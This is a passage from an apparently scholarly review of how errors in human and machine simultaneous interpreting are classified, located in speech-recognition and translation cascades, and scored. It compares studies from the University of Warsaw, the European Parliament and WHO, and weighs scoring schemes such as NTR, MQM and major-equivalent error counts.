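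One reduction shows why context matters. The doctor mentions osteoporosis, and the patient smiles and shakes her head. When the doctor asks, "Have you ever come across that word?", the interpreter doesn't translate the question. He tells the doctor that she hasn't and asks what it means. In a transcript without the patient's gesture, this would look like a missed question followed by an invented answer.

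### How much a speech loses

*MockConf* (Javorský, Bojar and Yvon, 2025) gives a sense of how much of a speech reaches the listener in some form. The dataset has about seven hours of recordings from practice conferences at a university, where master's students interpreted between Czech and English, French, German or Spanish. Five professional translators divided the transcripts into short spans and labelled each one. The table shows the share of the speakers' words under each label.

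| What happened to the words | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Translated | 42.8% | "share the screen with my presentation", kept whole |
| Paraphrased | 17.9% | "No one can predict what will or won't happen" became "Because many things can happen" |
| Summarised | 11.9% | "And what can you do as an expectant mother?" became "As for mothers" |
| Generalised | 4.7% | "gynaecologist" became "doctor" |
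| Left out, with information lost | 13.3% | A fact with no counterpart in the interpretation |
| Left out, with no information lost | 5.5% | Fillers such as "okay" |
| Replaced | 4.0% | "36.1" became "36.9" |

These students did not closely translate 57% of what they heard. The figure falls to about 17% if paraphrases, summaries, generalisations and harmless omissions all count as acceptable. The choice of what to count affects the result more here than any plausible difference between two interpreters would.

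The lower figure, 13.3%, may also include sensible cuts, because Javorský and colleagues call an omission "factual" when it changes the amount of information conveyed, whatever the student's reason. Professionals might lose less information than these students did. The labels are uncertain too. When two annotators labelled the same recording, their agreement was 0.41 on the speaker's words and only 0.25 on the interpreter's, on a scale where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

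Some researchers also use such labels to infer whether an omission was intentional. Javorský and colleagues cite a 2024 study of English-Japanese interpreting in which Zhao and colleagues treat summaries as intentional omissions and passages with no counterpart in the interpretation as unintentional ones. This is a reasonable first guess, because a good summary shows that the interpreter understood. But the rule would classify the untranslated question about osteoporosis as an unintentional omission, when the interpreter almost certainly left it out on purpose.

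### Judging intent or effect

The case for judging intent is strongest in training, because a student who failed to hear a repetition may next fail to hear something important, while one who skipped it on purpose needs no correction. Intent also helps predict how an interpreter will do in future, since lapses can affect any part of a speech but good deliberate cuts remove material the audience can spare. A score that penalises those cuts would encourage interpreters to translate everything, which some of Korpal's participants said would have made them miss more important points.

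The argument for judging omissions by their effect rather than the interpreter's intent is that listeners get only the translation. Cutting "in the rural districts" from the health official's sentence misleads the audience even if the interpreter does it on purpose, whereas accidentally missing an "okay" harms nobody. Evidence about intent is also weak, because interpreters must reconstruct afterwards what they were thinking during a few seconds of hard work, and may prefer to remember a mistake as a decision.

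When scoring a translation, it is better to judge an omission by its effect on listeners than by the interpreter's motive. Effect applies equally to people and machines, and judging by it does not reward an interpreter for explaining mistakes well. Motives are still worth recording when the aim is to find out why errors happen. Judging effect requires a stated audience and purpose, because how much a phrase matters depends on both. It also helps to mark the dispensable passages in the original before anyone hears a translation, as Korpal did. Otherwise, a scorer may decide that a phrase was unimportant because a favourite interpreter left it out.

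It is less clear whether a machine can choose to omit something, and one view is that it cannot. In a cascade, a phrase may be lost during speech recognition, before the translation program receives any text. Even when a language model shortens a sentence, it is producing a probable output, which need not involve any judgement about what the audience can do without. On this view, the term "strategic omission" applies only to people.

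On the other view, whether an omission is strategic depends on the interpreter's behaviour. An interpreter decides to cut a phrase in a fraction of a second and can't always explain the decision afterwards, but it counts as strategic because the interpreter cuts what listeners already have and keeps what they need. A language model that has the earlier sentences as context could do the same, and developers can instruct it to condense or train it on condensed translations. The developers would then be making part of the choice, because they decided how much the system may cut.

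Evaluators can test whether a system's omissions are useful without settling what counts as a choice. They can play it the same phrase in two speeches, one where the phrase repeats an earlier point and one where it is new. A system that drops the phrase only when it is a repetition is condensing usefully, while one that drops it in both speeches is losing information. Evaluators can also repeat Gile's experiment many times, since software does not get tired or become familiar with the recording. If a phrase disappears on some runs but not others, with the same audio and settings, the omission probably has little to do with what the listener needs.

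## Errors typical of machine interpreting

Barik based his classification on recordings of human interpreters. Most machine interpreting errors are also omissions, additions or substitutions, but human interpreters would never make some of them. Other machine errors affect timing or sentence breaks and leave the words almost intact.

### The Warsaw experiment

In *Experimenting with Machine Interpreting in the PL-EN Language Pair*, Korybski, Figiel and colleagues (2026) had people and machines interpret the same event at the University of Warsaw in June 2025. The event included an introduction in Polish, a 40-minute lecture in English by an expert on Japanese history, and a discussion in both languages. Two EU-accredited professionals worked in one booth and two final-year master's students in another, while two commercial systems received the same sound. The companies that made the systems,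 which both asked to remain anonymous, had tested the set-up with the university in May and offered live support on the day, so the systems probably ran about as well as the companies could get them to.

Two evaluators compared transcripts of three passages with the original. They counted omissions, additions, substitutions and errors of grammar.

| Passage | Accredited interpreters | Students | System 1 | System 2 |
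|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish to English, 899 words | 5 | 8 | 20 | 19 |
| English to Polish, 667 words | 4 | 14 | 18 | 17 |
| Polish to English, 507 words | 2 | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| Total | 11 | 27 | 53 | 51 |

The systems made almost five times as many errors as the professionals and about twice as many as the students. These ratios are rough because they come from a single event, with one pair of interpreters in each group. The paper does not describe hiding from the evaluators which transcripts came from machines.

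The professionals' total of 11 is very low. In Bozok and Kıncal's study, which also used Barik's scheme, professionals made about 65 omissions per person per talk. The Warsaw evaluators evidently let harmless cuts pass. For example, a student dropped the phrase "it seems to me", and Korybski and colleagues remark that this hardly harmed the sentence. Judging omissions by their effect is reasonable, but it means that the Warsaw counts are not comparable with those from stricter studies. The counts are also not weighted by severity, so a wrong article counts as much as a reversed meaning. Korybski and colleagues report that a higher proportion of the machines' errors distorted the meaning, but they give no separate figures for those errors.

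### Mistakes that interpreters do not make

In one Polish passage, the speaker told of a Japanese woman who kills herself in despair after a family takes her child to America. System 1 began, "They receive the Japanese, the kids are coming back to America". The Polish verb *odbierać* can mean "receive" or "take away", and the system used the wrong sense. This is an ordinary substitution, which Barik called a gross semantic error.

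The same sentence ended with "she, out of grief, out of desperation, he commits suicide". The speaker had said "she", and the system had already translated the word. But a Polish verb in the present tense has the same form for a man and a woman, and the system probably chose a pronoun for it without using the beginning of the sentence. Korybski and colleagues attribute the "he" to a failure to use context and to gender bias, a tendency to use the masculine when the immediate words don't show the gender. An interpreter who had just described a woman losing her child would know to say "she" without help from the verb.

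System 2 began its translation of the story with the word "Dot", having turned a full stop into a spoken word. "Dot" also appeared in the captions, so the error probably arose before speech synthesis. It is an addition, but it fits none of Barik's four types. System 2 also tended to add needless repetitions of "and".

The systems did worse when speakers corrected themselves. The lecturer started a quotation with "America is...", said "sorry" and began again with "The Pacific is our ocean". The professionals waited a moment and delivered only the finished quotation. System 2's Polish version meant, "America is sorry. Please circumnavigate the Pacific, it is our ocean." System 1 output one word, *jeden*, which means "one". This is an omission, but the output alone does not show what caused it. Across the three passages, the two human booths improved on the speaker's wording, as they did here,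 ten times as often as the machines.

Some mistakes were harder to notice. The speaker introduced a second story, the film *Sayonara*, which he or she thought was equally well known. System 1 translated this as "equally familiar to me", which is fluent and plausible, so an English listener has no reason to doubt it. System 2 called the film "Saisonara" and its star "Marlone Branda", perhaps because Polish adds case endings to names, but a listener who knows of Marlon Brando can work out who was meant.

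### Lost sentence breaks and wrong languages

Korybski and colleagues also list random language switches among the machines' errors, but give no example. An analysis of an older system shows how they can arise. In 2019, the European Parliament began working with companies on a cascade to caption its debates live in the EU's 24 official languages, so that deaf and hard-of-hearing people could follow them. Di Nuovo's *An experiment in error analysis of real-time speech machine translation* (2023) examined the prototype as it stood in November 2022, when it covered 19 languages. Di Nuovo worked for the Parliament unit in charge of the prototype, but her analysis was not the Parliament's official evaluation. Four annotators marked errors in transcripts of 18 short speeches and in 30 translations.

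The prototype identified the language of the speech before transcribing it. A French-speaking member was talking about people who had harassed the teacher Samuel Paty on the internet when the system briefly switched languages. It transcribed "on the internet" in Italian and the next few French sounds as the Czech words *Jsem jej petic*. The translation program then translated these words as Czech, and Italian readers saw a sentence meaning "They are a petition", though the speaker had not mentioned one. Di Nuovo suggested showing the detected language next to the caption, so that readers would at least know when the system had switched.

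Automatic language detection was still a weakness in 2025. When the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications, tested several systems, someone had to follow the discussion and enter the next speaker's language by hand, according to its *Report on the challenges and opportunities of the use of AI-powered interpretation* (2025).

The biggest fault in the prototype's transcripts, however, was sentence segmentation rather than language mix-ups, with full stops misplaced or missing. The standard measure of speech recognition, the word error rate, did not reveal this because it ignores punctuation. It divides the number of wrong, missing and extra words by the number of words in a correct transcript, so a missing "not" counts the same as any other missing word. The prototype's average of 6.43% looks good, but the annotators judged the transcripts more harshly than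 the word error rates had led Di Nuovo to expect.

One English speech shows how a missing full stop affects the later stages of a cascade. The member said that Putin had thrown Europe back to "a time we had hoped never to experience again". The next sentence was "A crisis of such dignity shows our true colours".

The recogniser transcribed most of the words correctly but left out the full stop and the "A" that followed it, so the two sentences reached the translation program as one. The program joined "never to experience again" to "crisis" and produced French that means roughly "we hope to have known no more crisis of this dignity shows our true colours". The member had hoped never to relive a time, but the French expresses a hope about crises and leaves "shows" without a subject. The prototype only produced captions, but a synthetic voice would have read the muddled sentence aloud without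 a pause at the missing full stop.

Barik's classes do not fit this error well. Very few words are missing or wrong, so the transcript would look nearly perfect if an analyst only counted them. An analyst could call the French sentence a gross phrasing change, but the cause was a missing boundary between two sentences that the recogniser had transcribed almost correctly.

Di Nuovo found that the translation step often corrected wrong word endings in the transcript but usually copied its full stops. Segmentation errors therefore tended to remain, while some errors that look worse in a transcript disappeared. People also found segmentation errors hard to classify. In the Romanian transcripts, one annotator gave more weight to unnecessary breaks and another to missing ones.

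Newer systems make better use of context, but speech recognition is still a major source of error. Ding's *Machine interpreting competitiveness* (2026) tested five commercial systems in February 2026 and found that recognition caused most of their major errors on a prepared speech.

### The World Health Organization's test

Departments at the World Health Organization (WHO) asked the organization's language staff whether AI interpreting could keep meetings multilingual when money was short. In response, WHO's interpretation team tested Wordly, a commercial system, and published the results in the 2025 *Report on WORDLY AI Interpretation*.

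The team used 18 speeches from the 2024 World Health Assembly, three in each of Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish. The speeches averaged under three minutes and were chosen for their difficulty, with strong accents, acronyms, proper names and cultural references. Half were very fast, and 14 contained figures. Wordly translated each speech into the other five languages, which made 90 interpretations. For 12 speeches, the testers told Wordly which language to expect. The other six ran as a multilingual series, and Wordly had to detect each change of language itself.

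Graders divided each speech into segments of one or two sentences and gave each segment 1 for good, 0.5 for poor or 0 for unacceptable. They marked the content, and considered expression and delivery only where these affected the meaning. The pass mark was 75%, which an interpretation would just reach if half its segments were good and half poor. The graders also noted "reputational risks", meaning errors that could expose a speaker to ridicule, cause a diplomatic incident or disrupt the meeting, and one of these was enough to fail an interpretation.

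The average mark was 46%, below the 50% that a speech would have scored if every segment had been poor. Only one interpretation, of an Australian speech from English into French, reached the pass mark, with 83%. But it contained one reputational risk, so it failed under the team's rule and no interpretation passed. The graders found 228 risks in total, about two and a half per interpretation.

These marks should be read with some caution. WHO's interpreters have a stake in the result, and they began the study after deciding from a few earlier cases that AI interpreting was not good enough for WHO meetings. The team also did not grade human interpreters on the same speeches, so the test does not show what a professional would have scored. Where no grader knew both languages, the team used an English translation. The individual errors are stronger evidence than the average mark, because anyone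 who knows the languages can check them against the recordings.

The speaker often affected the score more than the language did. Russia's speech scored 71% into English, while Uzbekistan's, also in Russian but with a thicker accent, scored 16%. A nervous Senegalese speaker with a difficult accent scored between 7% and 31%. Accents also troubled the students in Kıncal's experiment. Speed seems to have mattered less. Spain's speech, the fastest at 185 words a minute, still averaged 65%, whereas Gerver's interpreters were already making more errors of every kind at 164 words a minute. However, the graders noticed that high speed made Wordly's versions less complete.

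### Finding the step where an error arose

WHO's test provides a way to locate errors without access to the software. A mistake that appears in every target language probably arose before translation. Greece became "Chris" and Haiti became "Heidy" in all languages. These errors sound like the original names, which suggests that the recogniser got them wrong. A Chinese phrase about "stratified health" became "airplane health" in every language. In Mandarin, *fēnjí* ("graded") sounds close to *fēijī* ("aeroplane"), so this too was probably a recognition error.

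The method can separate recognition errors from many translation errors, but it is not conclusive, because some systems translate through English and a mistake at that stage would also reach every language. One speaker described a reduction in maternal mortality "by about 70%". In the French and Russian versions this became "to about 70%", the same mistake as in the invented example of the health official. WHO mentions the mistake only in those two languages and blames complex grammar, so the recogniser probably transcribed the sentence correctly.

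Translation can also fail when speech recognition works. The delegate of Bangladesh ended an English speech with "Joy Bangla", a Bengali slogan that means "Hail Bengal". The system recognized the words, since they appeared in the output, but the translation program treated them as the name of a woman chairing the meeting. It therefore used feminine forms for the chair in languages that mark gender. The synthetic voice read the result as an ordinary closing courtesy. According to WHO, an interpreter who did not know the slogan would have repeated or omitted it.

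This is a substitution, but an analyst could count it as one error or two, because the single wrong guess got both the chair's name and gender wrong. Wordly also mistakenly referred to Dr Moeti, then WHO's regional director for Africa, as a man.

Speech synthesis can add errors. WHO's graders found significant differences between Wordly's transcripts and its audio, so they always marked the audio. In Arabic, wrong vowels changed the meaning of some words, and in Russian, stress on the wrong syllable made some words hard to understand. When Spain's delegate referred to terrorist attacks by Hamas, Wordly's transcript named the US instead, and the Arabic audio said "Ifer", which means nothing. Anyone who relied on the transcript might have thought that Spain had accused the US of terrorism, while an Arabic listener would have known only that a word was wrong.

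In the multilingual series, Wordly took a sentence or two to switch to a new language. It also interpreted the English-speaking chair from English into English, often inaccurately. The series averaged 40%, compared with 48% for the speeches with a preset language, though the speeches differed. WHO concluded that AI interpreting was unfit for meetings with outsiders, and recommended that even internal meetings include staff who understood the languages used. In January 2026, ITU used AI interpreting throughout one of its own meetings. According to ITU's *Summary record of the seventeenth meeting* (2026), some delegates noticed improvement but still thought the quality too low for formal or technical meetings.

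### Delay and lost endings

Wordly sometimes began speaking more than 32 seconds after the speaker had started, whereas interpreters usually wait no more than five seconds. WHO's graders found the pause disturbing, but they were more concerned that Wordly did not always deliver the last sentences of a speech because it was so far behind.

Software that falls behind can translate the middle of a speech late instead of skipping part of it, as interpreters do in what Barik calls delay omissions. But it can still lose the ending if the meeting moves on before it catches up.

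Researchers have several ways to measure delay. Polák, Papi and colleagues (2025), in *Better Late Than Never*, start from a listener's question: how long does it take, on average, for a piece of information to appear in the translation? They match each translated word with the source word it corresponds to and calculate the time between the two. This is close to the interpreter's ear-voice span. But matching words across languages is laborious, so most tests compare the translation with an ideal one that keeps perfect pace with the speaker:

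ideal time of word *n* = start of sentence + (*n* − 1) × length of sentence ÷ number of words

delay = average of (actual time − ideal time)

If a speaker takes ten seconds over a sentence that has 20 words in translation, an ideal system would deliver a word every half second, and the fifth word would come two seconds after the start. If it comes after six seconds, its delay is four seconds. The word count is taken from the system's translation or a human reference translation, whichever is longer. An older formula used only the reference, so a system that produced far too many words could get a negative delay.

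Even so, the usual formulas can rank the same systems in substantially different orders, as Polák and colleagues found with the five official measures in the 2023 IWSLT test. Most of the problem came from testing on recordings already divided into sentences. When each sentence ended, the test software let the system output the rest of its translation with no further delay. In a meeting, the system has to detect the end of a sentence itself, which took about half a second in one of their examples. Some systems produced most of their translation after the input had ended, so their scores were a poor guide to how they would perform live. Polák and colleagues therefore count only the words that a system outputs before the recording ends.

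Xue, Ouyang and Li (2026), in *A Practical Evaluation Method for Long-Form Simultaneous Speech-to-Speech Translation*, adapted this measure to spoken output. They first transcribe the translated speech and find the time of each word, because some end-to-end systems provide no text. A program then matches the translated sentences to the originals, and the researchers calculate the delay for each pair.

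In a test of two systems on five English talks of about ten minutes each, delay usually grew as a talk went on. Near the end, the spoken Japanese was more than 200 seconds behind the speaker. A Japanese sentence typically took up to three seconds longer to say than the English original, and if each of 100 sentences runs two seconds over, the voice finishes 200 seconds late. Chinese sentences were generally shorter than the English ones, and one of the systems kept a small, stable delay when translating into Chinese. When the target language takes longer to speak, interpreters can condense, but a system that translates everything at normal speaking speed has to fall behind.

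The average delay hides much of this. For Seed LiveInterpret 2.0, the stronger of the two systems, the average into Japanese was only 9.4 seconds. Xue and colleagues exclude from this average the words that come after the speaker has finished, which have the longest delays. They also exclude passages that the system never translated, because a missing sentence has no delay, but give those passages the lowest quality score. An evaluator who reads only the delay figure would therefore miss lost endings. It would help to record until the system stops, and to report how late it finished and which sentences it never translated.

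Seed LiveInterpret 2.0 also shows a gap between text and voice in Japanese. The system supplies the text to be spoken. When Xue and colleagues transcribed the speech with a speech recogniser, about 27% of the characters differed from that text. A second recogniser gave almost the same figure, so they suspect that the errors were in the voice rather than the transcription.

### Captions that rewrite themselves

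Caption systems can avoid some of this delay by showing provisional words and overwriting them later, as Iranzo-Sánchez and colleagues did to cut it below two seconds. Researchers call this flicker, and *MeetDot* (2021) notes that it makes captions mentally demanding to read. According to *Don't Discard Fixed-Window Audio Segmentation in Speech-to-Text Translation* (2022), systems that translate sooner usually flicker more, because an early guess is more likely to need correction.

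The usual measure of flicker is erasure, which comes from *Re-Translation Strategies For Long Form, Simultaneous, Spoken Language Translation* (2019). It counts the words the system must delete from the end of one caption to produce the next. In a March 2026 test by the research firm Slator, a caption translated from Spanish first read, "When you make a demand what is the minimum economic amount". A moment later, "demand" became "claim". Only one word changed, but the captions match only as far as "When you make a", so the erasure is seven of the 11 words. The finished caption had 18 words. Dividing the total erasure by the final length gives 7 ÷ 18, or about 0.39 deleted words per word of the finished caption.

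Slator recorded the captions of five meeting products in 14 language combinations, extracted ten images a second and counted the changes. All five products rewrote their captions, with stability scores ranging from 74.9 out of 100 for Zoom's own captions to 88.6 for DeepL's captions in Zoom. DeepL commissioned the test, and its products ran with a glossary of special terms while Google Meet, Microsoft Teams and Zoom used their standard settings. The ranking is therefore less reliable than the finding that every product rewrote its captions.

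A caption can be wrong for a while before the system corrects it. In one of Slator's Korean examples, a caption said that the fourth quarter "ended about 10 days", then that it "is now about 10 days", and finally that it "ended about 10 days ago". Anyone who looked away after the second version would have misunderstood, though the final transcript is correct. Scoring only the final text on screen, as Ding did, misses such errors; that study also left out delay. Evaluators could count these changes separately, as Gerver did with interpreters' corrections.

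However, rewriting seems to be a fairly mild fault. In *Continuous Rating as Reliable Human Evaluation of Simultaneous Speech Translation* (2022), viewers of live captions had an average comprehension score of 0.36 without flicker, and 0.33 and 0.31 in two layouts with flicker, but these differences were not statistically significant. With captions prepared offline, the score was 0.59. A stable caption that arrives much later may serve viewers worse than one that changes. Evaluators should therefore report delay and erasure together, because a system can improve either one by worsening the other.

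### The errors side by side

The table gives examples from these tests. Where the developers have published no internal record, the step listed is the most likely one. The entries in the last column are judgements from the output and assume that the listener or reader does not know the original language. The most absurd errors are often the easiest to notice and discount. A fluent sentence with the wrong number or disease has no obvious sign of error, as when "Ebola" replaced "hepatitis" in one of WHO's Arabic interpretations.

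| Error | Barik's class | Step where it arose | Could a listener notice? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dot" spoken at the start of a sentence | Addition, but none of his four types | Before the voice, since captions showed it too | Yes | Korybski and colleagues |
| "She" becomes "he" within a sentence | Substitution | Translation | Yes, the pronouns clash | Korybski and colleagues |
| "Equally well known" becomes "equally familiar to me" | Substitution | Translation | No | Korybski and colleagues |
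| A sentence shrinks to the word "one" | Omission | Unknown | Yes, but not what is missing | Korybski and colleagues |
| French transcribed as Czech becomes "They are a petition" | Substitution | Language detection, before recognition | Probably, the sentence does not fit | Di Nuovo |
| Two sentences merge after a missing full stop | None fits well | Recognition, which placed the sentence breaks | Yes, though not what the speaker meant | Di Nuovo |
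| "Stratified health" becomes "airplane health" | Substitution | Recognition | Yes | WHO |
| "By about 70%" becomes "to about 70%" | Substitution | Translation | No | WHO |
| "Hepatitis" becomes "Ebola" | Substitution | Unknown | No | WHO |
| A slogan becomes the name of a female chair | Substitution | Translation | Only if they know the chair | WHO |
| "Hamas" becomes "Ifer" in the Arabic audio | Substitution | Unclear, since the transcript said "US" | Yes, but not which name was meant | WHO |
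| The last sentences never arrive | Omission | Delay built up over the whole cascade | Only if the ending sounds abrupt | WHO |
| The voice falls over 200 seconds behind | None | Voice, because the translation takes longer to say | Yes, once the speaker stops | Xue and colleagues |
| A caption changes from "ended" to "is now" and back | None | Recognition and repeated translation | Yes, if they are watching at the time | Slator |

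## Turning errors into a score

The Warsaw evaluators did not weight errors by severity, so their totals do not measure how badly each version would have misled an audience. Most scoring schemes give worse errors more penalty points. Designers of such schemes must decide how much speech one error can cover, how to grade severity, how many points to assign to each grade, and whether to divide the total by length. Any of these decisions can change which of two versions scores better.

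### How much speech one error covers

Word error rate counts errors in single words, the smallest unit, so it penalises any wording that differs from the original. *Quality assessment in interlingual live subtitling* (Romero-Fresco and Pöchhacker, 2017) gives the example of a speaker who pads a remark about a performance with "well", "you know" and "I mean". Subtitles that keep the remark and drop the padding are only 52% accurate by this measure, though most countries' subtitling standards would accept them as fully correct.

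Word matching works even less well between two languages, so Romero-Fresco and Pöchhacker count errors by the *idea unit*, a stretch of speech with a single intonation pattern, usually about seven words long. Some idea units can stand alone, like a sentence, while others add a detail such as when or where. Dropping "this morning" from "The blaze started this morning at the front of the house" is a minor error, because the rest still makes sense. Dropping "last night" from "The rain started last night" is worse, because viewers learn almost nothing from the remaining words.

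Ding uses a much larger unit, the key-message segment, which contains one core message and its supporting detail. Two expert raters divided each of her source texts into about 25 segments, averaging more than 40 words each in the prepared speech. Raters normally record at most one major error per segment, adding a second only if it damages the message in a distinct way, but they can record any number of minor errors. Ding prefers the large unit because she thinks very small ones draw raters' attention to surface detail and away from the message.

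### The NTR model

Romero-Fresco and Pöchhacker designed the NTR model for translated live subtitles. Broadcasters often make live subtitles by *respeaking*, in which a person listens to a programme and repeats it into speech recognition software. In the translated version of the job, the respeaker also translates. The formula is

NTR accuracy = (N − T − R) ÷ N × 100

N is the number of words in the subtitles, not in the original speech. T is the total deduction for translation errors, and R is the total deduction for recognition errors, where the software gets the respeaker's words wrong. Translation errors can affect content or form. Evaluators label content errors with Barik's omissions, additions and substitutions, while form errors involve grammar, terminology and style. Evaluators deduct one of three amounts for each error.

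| Grade | Deduction | What happens to the viewer |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 0.25 | Loses a detail but can follow the meaning |
| Major | 0.5 | Loses the content of a whole idea unit |
| Critical | 1 | Receives a false meaning that makes sense in context |

If the speaker says the government cut spending by 15% and the subtitle reads 50%, the error is critical. Errors of form cannot be critical, because any that mislead viewers count as errors of content. For example, if the Spanish for "Third World War" appears without capitals in a programme about developing countries, viewers may think it means a war in the third world.

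Changes that lose nothing, or that help the viewer, are *effective editions* and carry no penalty. An omission that loses an idea unit is penalized even if the subtitler made it on purpose, because an evaluator usually cannot tell whether it was deliberate.

Subtitles need a score of at least 98% to be acceptable. Romero-Fresco and Pöchhacker also convert this score to marks out of ten, where 98% earns five, each further 0.4 percentage points earns another mark, and anything under 96% earns zero. The 98% threshold comes from subtitles in the same language as the programme. *Accuracy of automatic and human live captions in English* (Romero-Fresco and Fresno, 2023) also uses it for such subtitles. Even for these subtitles, the threshold is partly a convention, and *Assessing live subtitling quality across languages and cultures* questions whether it is equally valid in every country.

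Researchers now also apply the model to interpreters. They usually leave out R, because no software comes between an interpreter and the audience. For a cascade system, R can cover the recogniser's mistakes if the transcript is available. Counting an error under R instead of T helps a developer find its cause but doesn't change the score, because the deductions are the same.

*Joining Forces for Quality Assessment in Simultaneous Interpreting* (Alonso-Bacigalupe, 2023) scored four students' versions of one English speech with the NTR model and three other schemes. Three of the four schemes ranked the students in the same order, and the other swapped the two weakest. The NTR model gave weaker students much higher marks than the other schemes did. The lowest-ranked student got 8.5 out of ten with NTR and between 6.4 and 6.9 with the others. With only four students, this is weak evidence that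 the model ranks interpreters correctly, but it does show that marks from different schemes should not be compared.

### MQM

Multidimensional Quality Metrics, or MQM, came out of two EU projects on written translation between 2012 and 2018. It is a catalogue of error types from which users choose those that suit their purpose, then add severity grades and weights. Freitag, Foster and colleagues at Google built a version for machine translation in *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021). They reasoned that anyone who gives a translation an overall score is already reacting to its errors, so it is better to have professional translators mark each error.

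The translators read the whole document, highlighted each error, and labelled it by category and severity. A major error is a true mistake and adds 5 points, a minor error is an imperfection and adds 1, and a neutral error is a matter of taste and adds 0. A minor punctuation error adds 0.1, and a segment too garbled to analyse scores 25. Translators could mark at most five errors per segment, which is usually a sentence, so each segment scores between 0 (perfect) and 25. The final score is the average over translators and segments. *The Devil is in the Errors* (2023), which has language models do the marking, uses the same weights.

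Freitag and colleagues rescored ten English-to-German translations from a 2020 competition, three of them by people. The competition's ratings had placed one human translation last, but under MQM it came third, behind the other two human translations.

They decided against a "critical" grade because what counts as critical depends on the context, and they were scoring news texts for no particular reader. That objection is weaker for a live event, where evaluators can find out who is listening and what the listeners will do with the information.

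Despite the low weight for punctuation, a punctuation error that changes the meaning counts as major and loses the full five points. The missing full stop that merged two sentences in the European Parliament's prototype is such an error. Neither MQM in this form nor the NTR formula deducts anything for delay. Under the NTR model, the evaluator comments on delay in a written assessment, which takes precedence over the percentage when the two conflict.

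### Five minor errors for one major

Ding's score for meaning is the major-equivalent error count:

major-equivalent error count = major errors + (minor errors ÷ 5)

A major error distorts, contradicts or omits the key message of a segment. A minor error makes the translation less precise but leaves the key message intact, for example by dropping an item from a list or getting a term slightly wrong. Her raters marked the quality of the Chinese separately, so clumsy phrasing does not affect the error count.

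To choose the ratio, Ding informally asked ten practising interpreters how many minor errors would do as much harm to communication as one major error. Five was both the most common answer and the median. Freitag and colleagues had arrived at the same ratio by keeping the minor weight at 1, trying major weights from 1 to 10, and recalculating the system rankings on repeated samples of the data. A major weight of 5 offered the best compromise between stable rankings and clear differences between systems. The MQM standard recommended a major weight of 10.

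This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the interpreters estimated harm to listeners, while the Google team looked for a weight that ranked translation systems consistently. Neither group measured what listeners understood.

Ding therefore checked how much the ratio mattered. On one of her prepared texts, the strongest machine beat 15 of the 26 human interpreters when only major errors counted, 18 at a ratio of 10:1, 21 at 5:1 and 22 at 3:1. Interpreters drop many small details, so the machine's rank rises as minor errors count for more. The NTR model gives minor errors even more weight, deducting only twice as much for a major error as for a minor one, and four times as much for a critical error as for a minor one.

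The count is not divided by the length of the speech. That works when everyone interprets the same recordings, but an equally good interpreter would get a higher count on a longer speech.

The size of the unit also matters when one sentence contains several serious mistakes. In *AI, technology and the spoken word*, Braun and Singureanu (2026) used the NTR model to score machine interpreting in simulated court hearings in English and Romanian. In one English sentence, the law presumes a defendant innocent until the evidence satisfies the court that he dishonestly took someone's property. In the Romanian version, the evidence has to "please" a listener whom the machine addresses with the informal "you". Braun and Singureanu found three critical errors and four lesser ones in the 31-word Romanian sentence and deducted 4.5 points. Under Ding's scheme, the sentence would probably count as one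 major error, perhaps two, plus a few minor ones. Counting errors in smaller units makes a complete breakdown more visible, but it also means a single bad sentence can dominate the score of a short speech.

### One sentence under each scheme

The health official's sentence about maternal mortality shows how much these choices matter. The interpreter left out "in the rural districts" and condensed the three causes, while the machine changed "fell by" to "fell to". Suppose first that both of the interpreter's errors are rated minor and the machine's error gets the highest severity rating in each scheme. The interpreter used 15 words and gets an NTR score of (15 − 0.5) ÷ 15 × 100, or 96.7%. The machine used 24 words and gets (24 − 1) ÷ 24 × 100, or 95.8%.

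The interpreter's errors are all minor in the first five rows of the table. Lower is better for the counts and for MQM, and higher is better for NTR.

| Scoring method | Interpreter | Machine | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw count | 2 | 1 | Machine |
| Major-equivalent error count | 0.4 | 1.0 | Interpreter |
| MQM weights | 2 | 5 | Interpreter |
| NTR, "fell to" critical | 96.7% | 95.8% | Interpreter |
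| NTR, "fell to" only major | 96.7% | 97.9% | Machine |
| Major-equivalent error count, missing "in the rural districts" major | 1.2 | 1.0 | Machine |
| NTR, "fell to" and missing "in the rural districts" both critical | 91.7% | 95.8% | Machine |

The raw count favours the machine because it weights all errors equally. Before scores are divided by length, the interpreter scores better only if the machine's error is weighted more than twice as heavily as a minor one. That is the case under MQM and the major-equivalent count, and under NTR if the error is critical.

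An evaluator might grade "fell to" as only major, on the grounds that "fell to about 70 per cent" sounds odd enough to make listeners suspicious. Both versions would then lose exactly 0.5 points under NTR, and the machine would score higher only because it used more words. N counts the words of the translation, so a concise interpreter scores lower for the same deduction. Dividing by the speaker's 24 words instead would give both versions 97.9%.

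The last two rows grade the missing phrase more severely, because listeners may take the figure to cover the whole country. Romero-Fresco and Pöchhacker treat a very similar case as a critical error. A speaker said the big question was the US and whether it would slip into recession, and the subtitles left out "the US and", so viewers would think the UK was at risk. By that standard the interpreter's omission is critical too, and the machine scores better under both schemes.

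No formula can settle the ranking, because it depends on a judgement about one phrase. Evaluators should agree on how to grade such omissions before they see the translations, and publish the result under more than one grading when the scores are close. A sentence is also far too short for a reliable NTR score. In a 15-word translation, a single minor error lowers the score by 1.7 percentage points, and none of the scores in the table reaches 98%.

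### Respeaking against interpreters in 2022

An earlier study shows the same effects in real speeches. In *A Semi-Automated Live Interlingual Communication Workflow Featuring Intralingual Respeaking*, Korybski, Davitti and colleagues (2022) tested a way to work around the weak speech recognition of the time. In late 2020, they ran leading recognisers on speeches from the European Parliament, but the transcripts contained too many errors to translate. So they had professional respeakers repeat the English speeches into software trained on the respeakers' voices, and passed the text to eTranslation, the European Commission's translation program.

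They compared the output with that of the Parliament's own accredited interpreters on three English speeches, lasting from just over two minutes to eleven and a half. Pairs of evaluators scored the Spanish, Italian, French and Polish versions with the NTR model, leaving out R, which counts recognition errors.

| Language | Interpreters | Respeaking and machine translation |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 98.3% | 98.9% |
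| Italian | 98.9% | 98.5% |
| French | 99.5% | 99.2% |
| Polish | 98.7% | 98.6% |

The interpreters scored slightly higher in three of the four languages. In the 12 comparisons of single speeches, they won six, lost five and tied one. They omitted more but also made many more helpful edits, while the machine translation had more errors of style and grammar, most of them minor.

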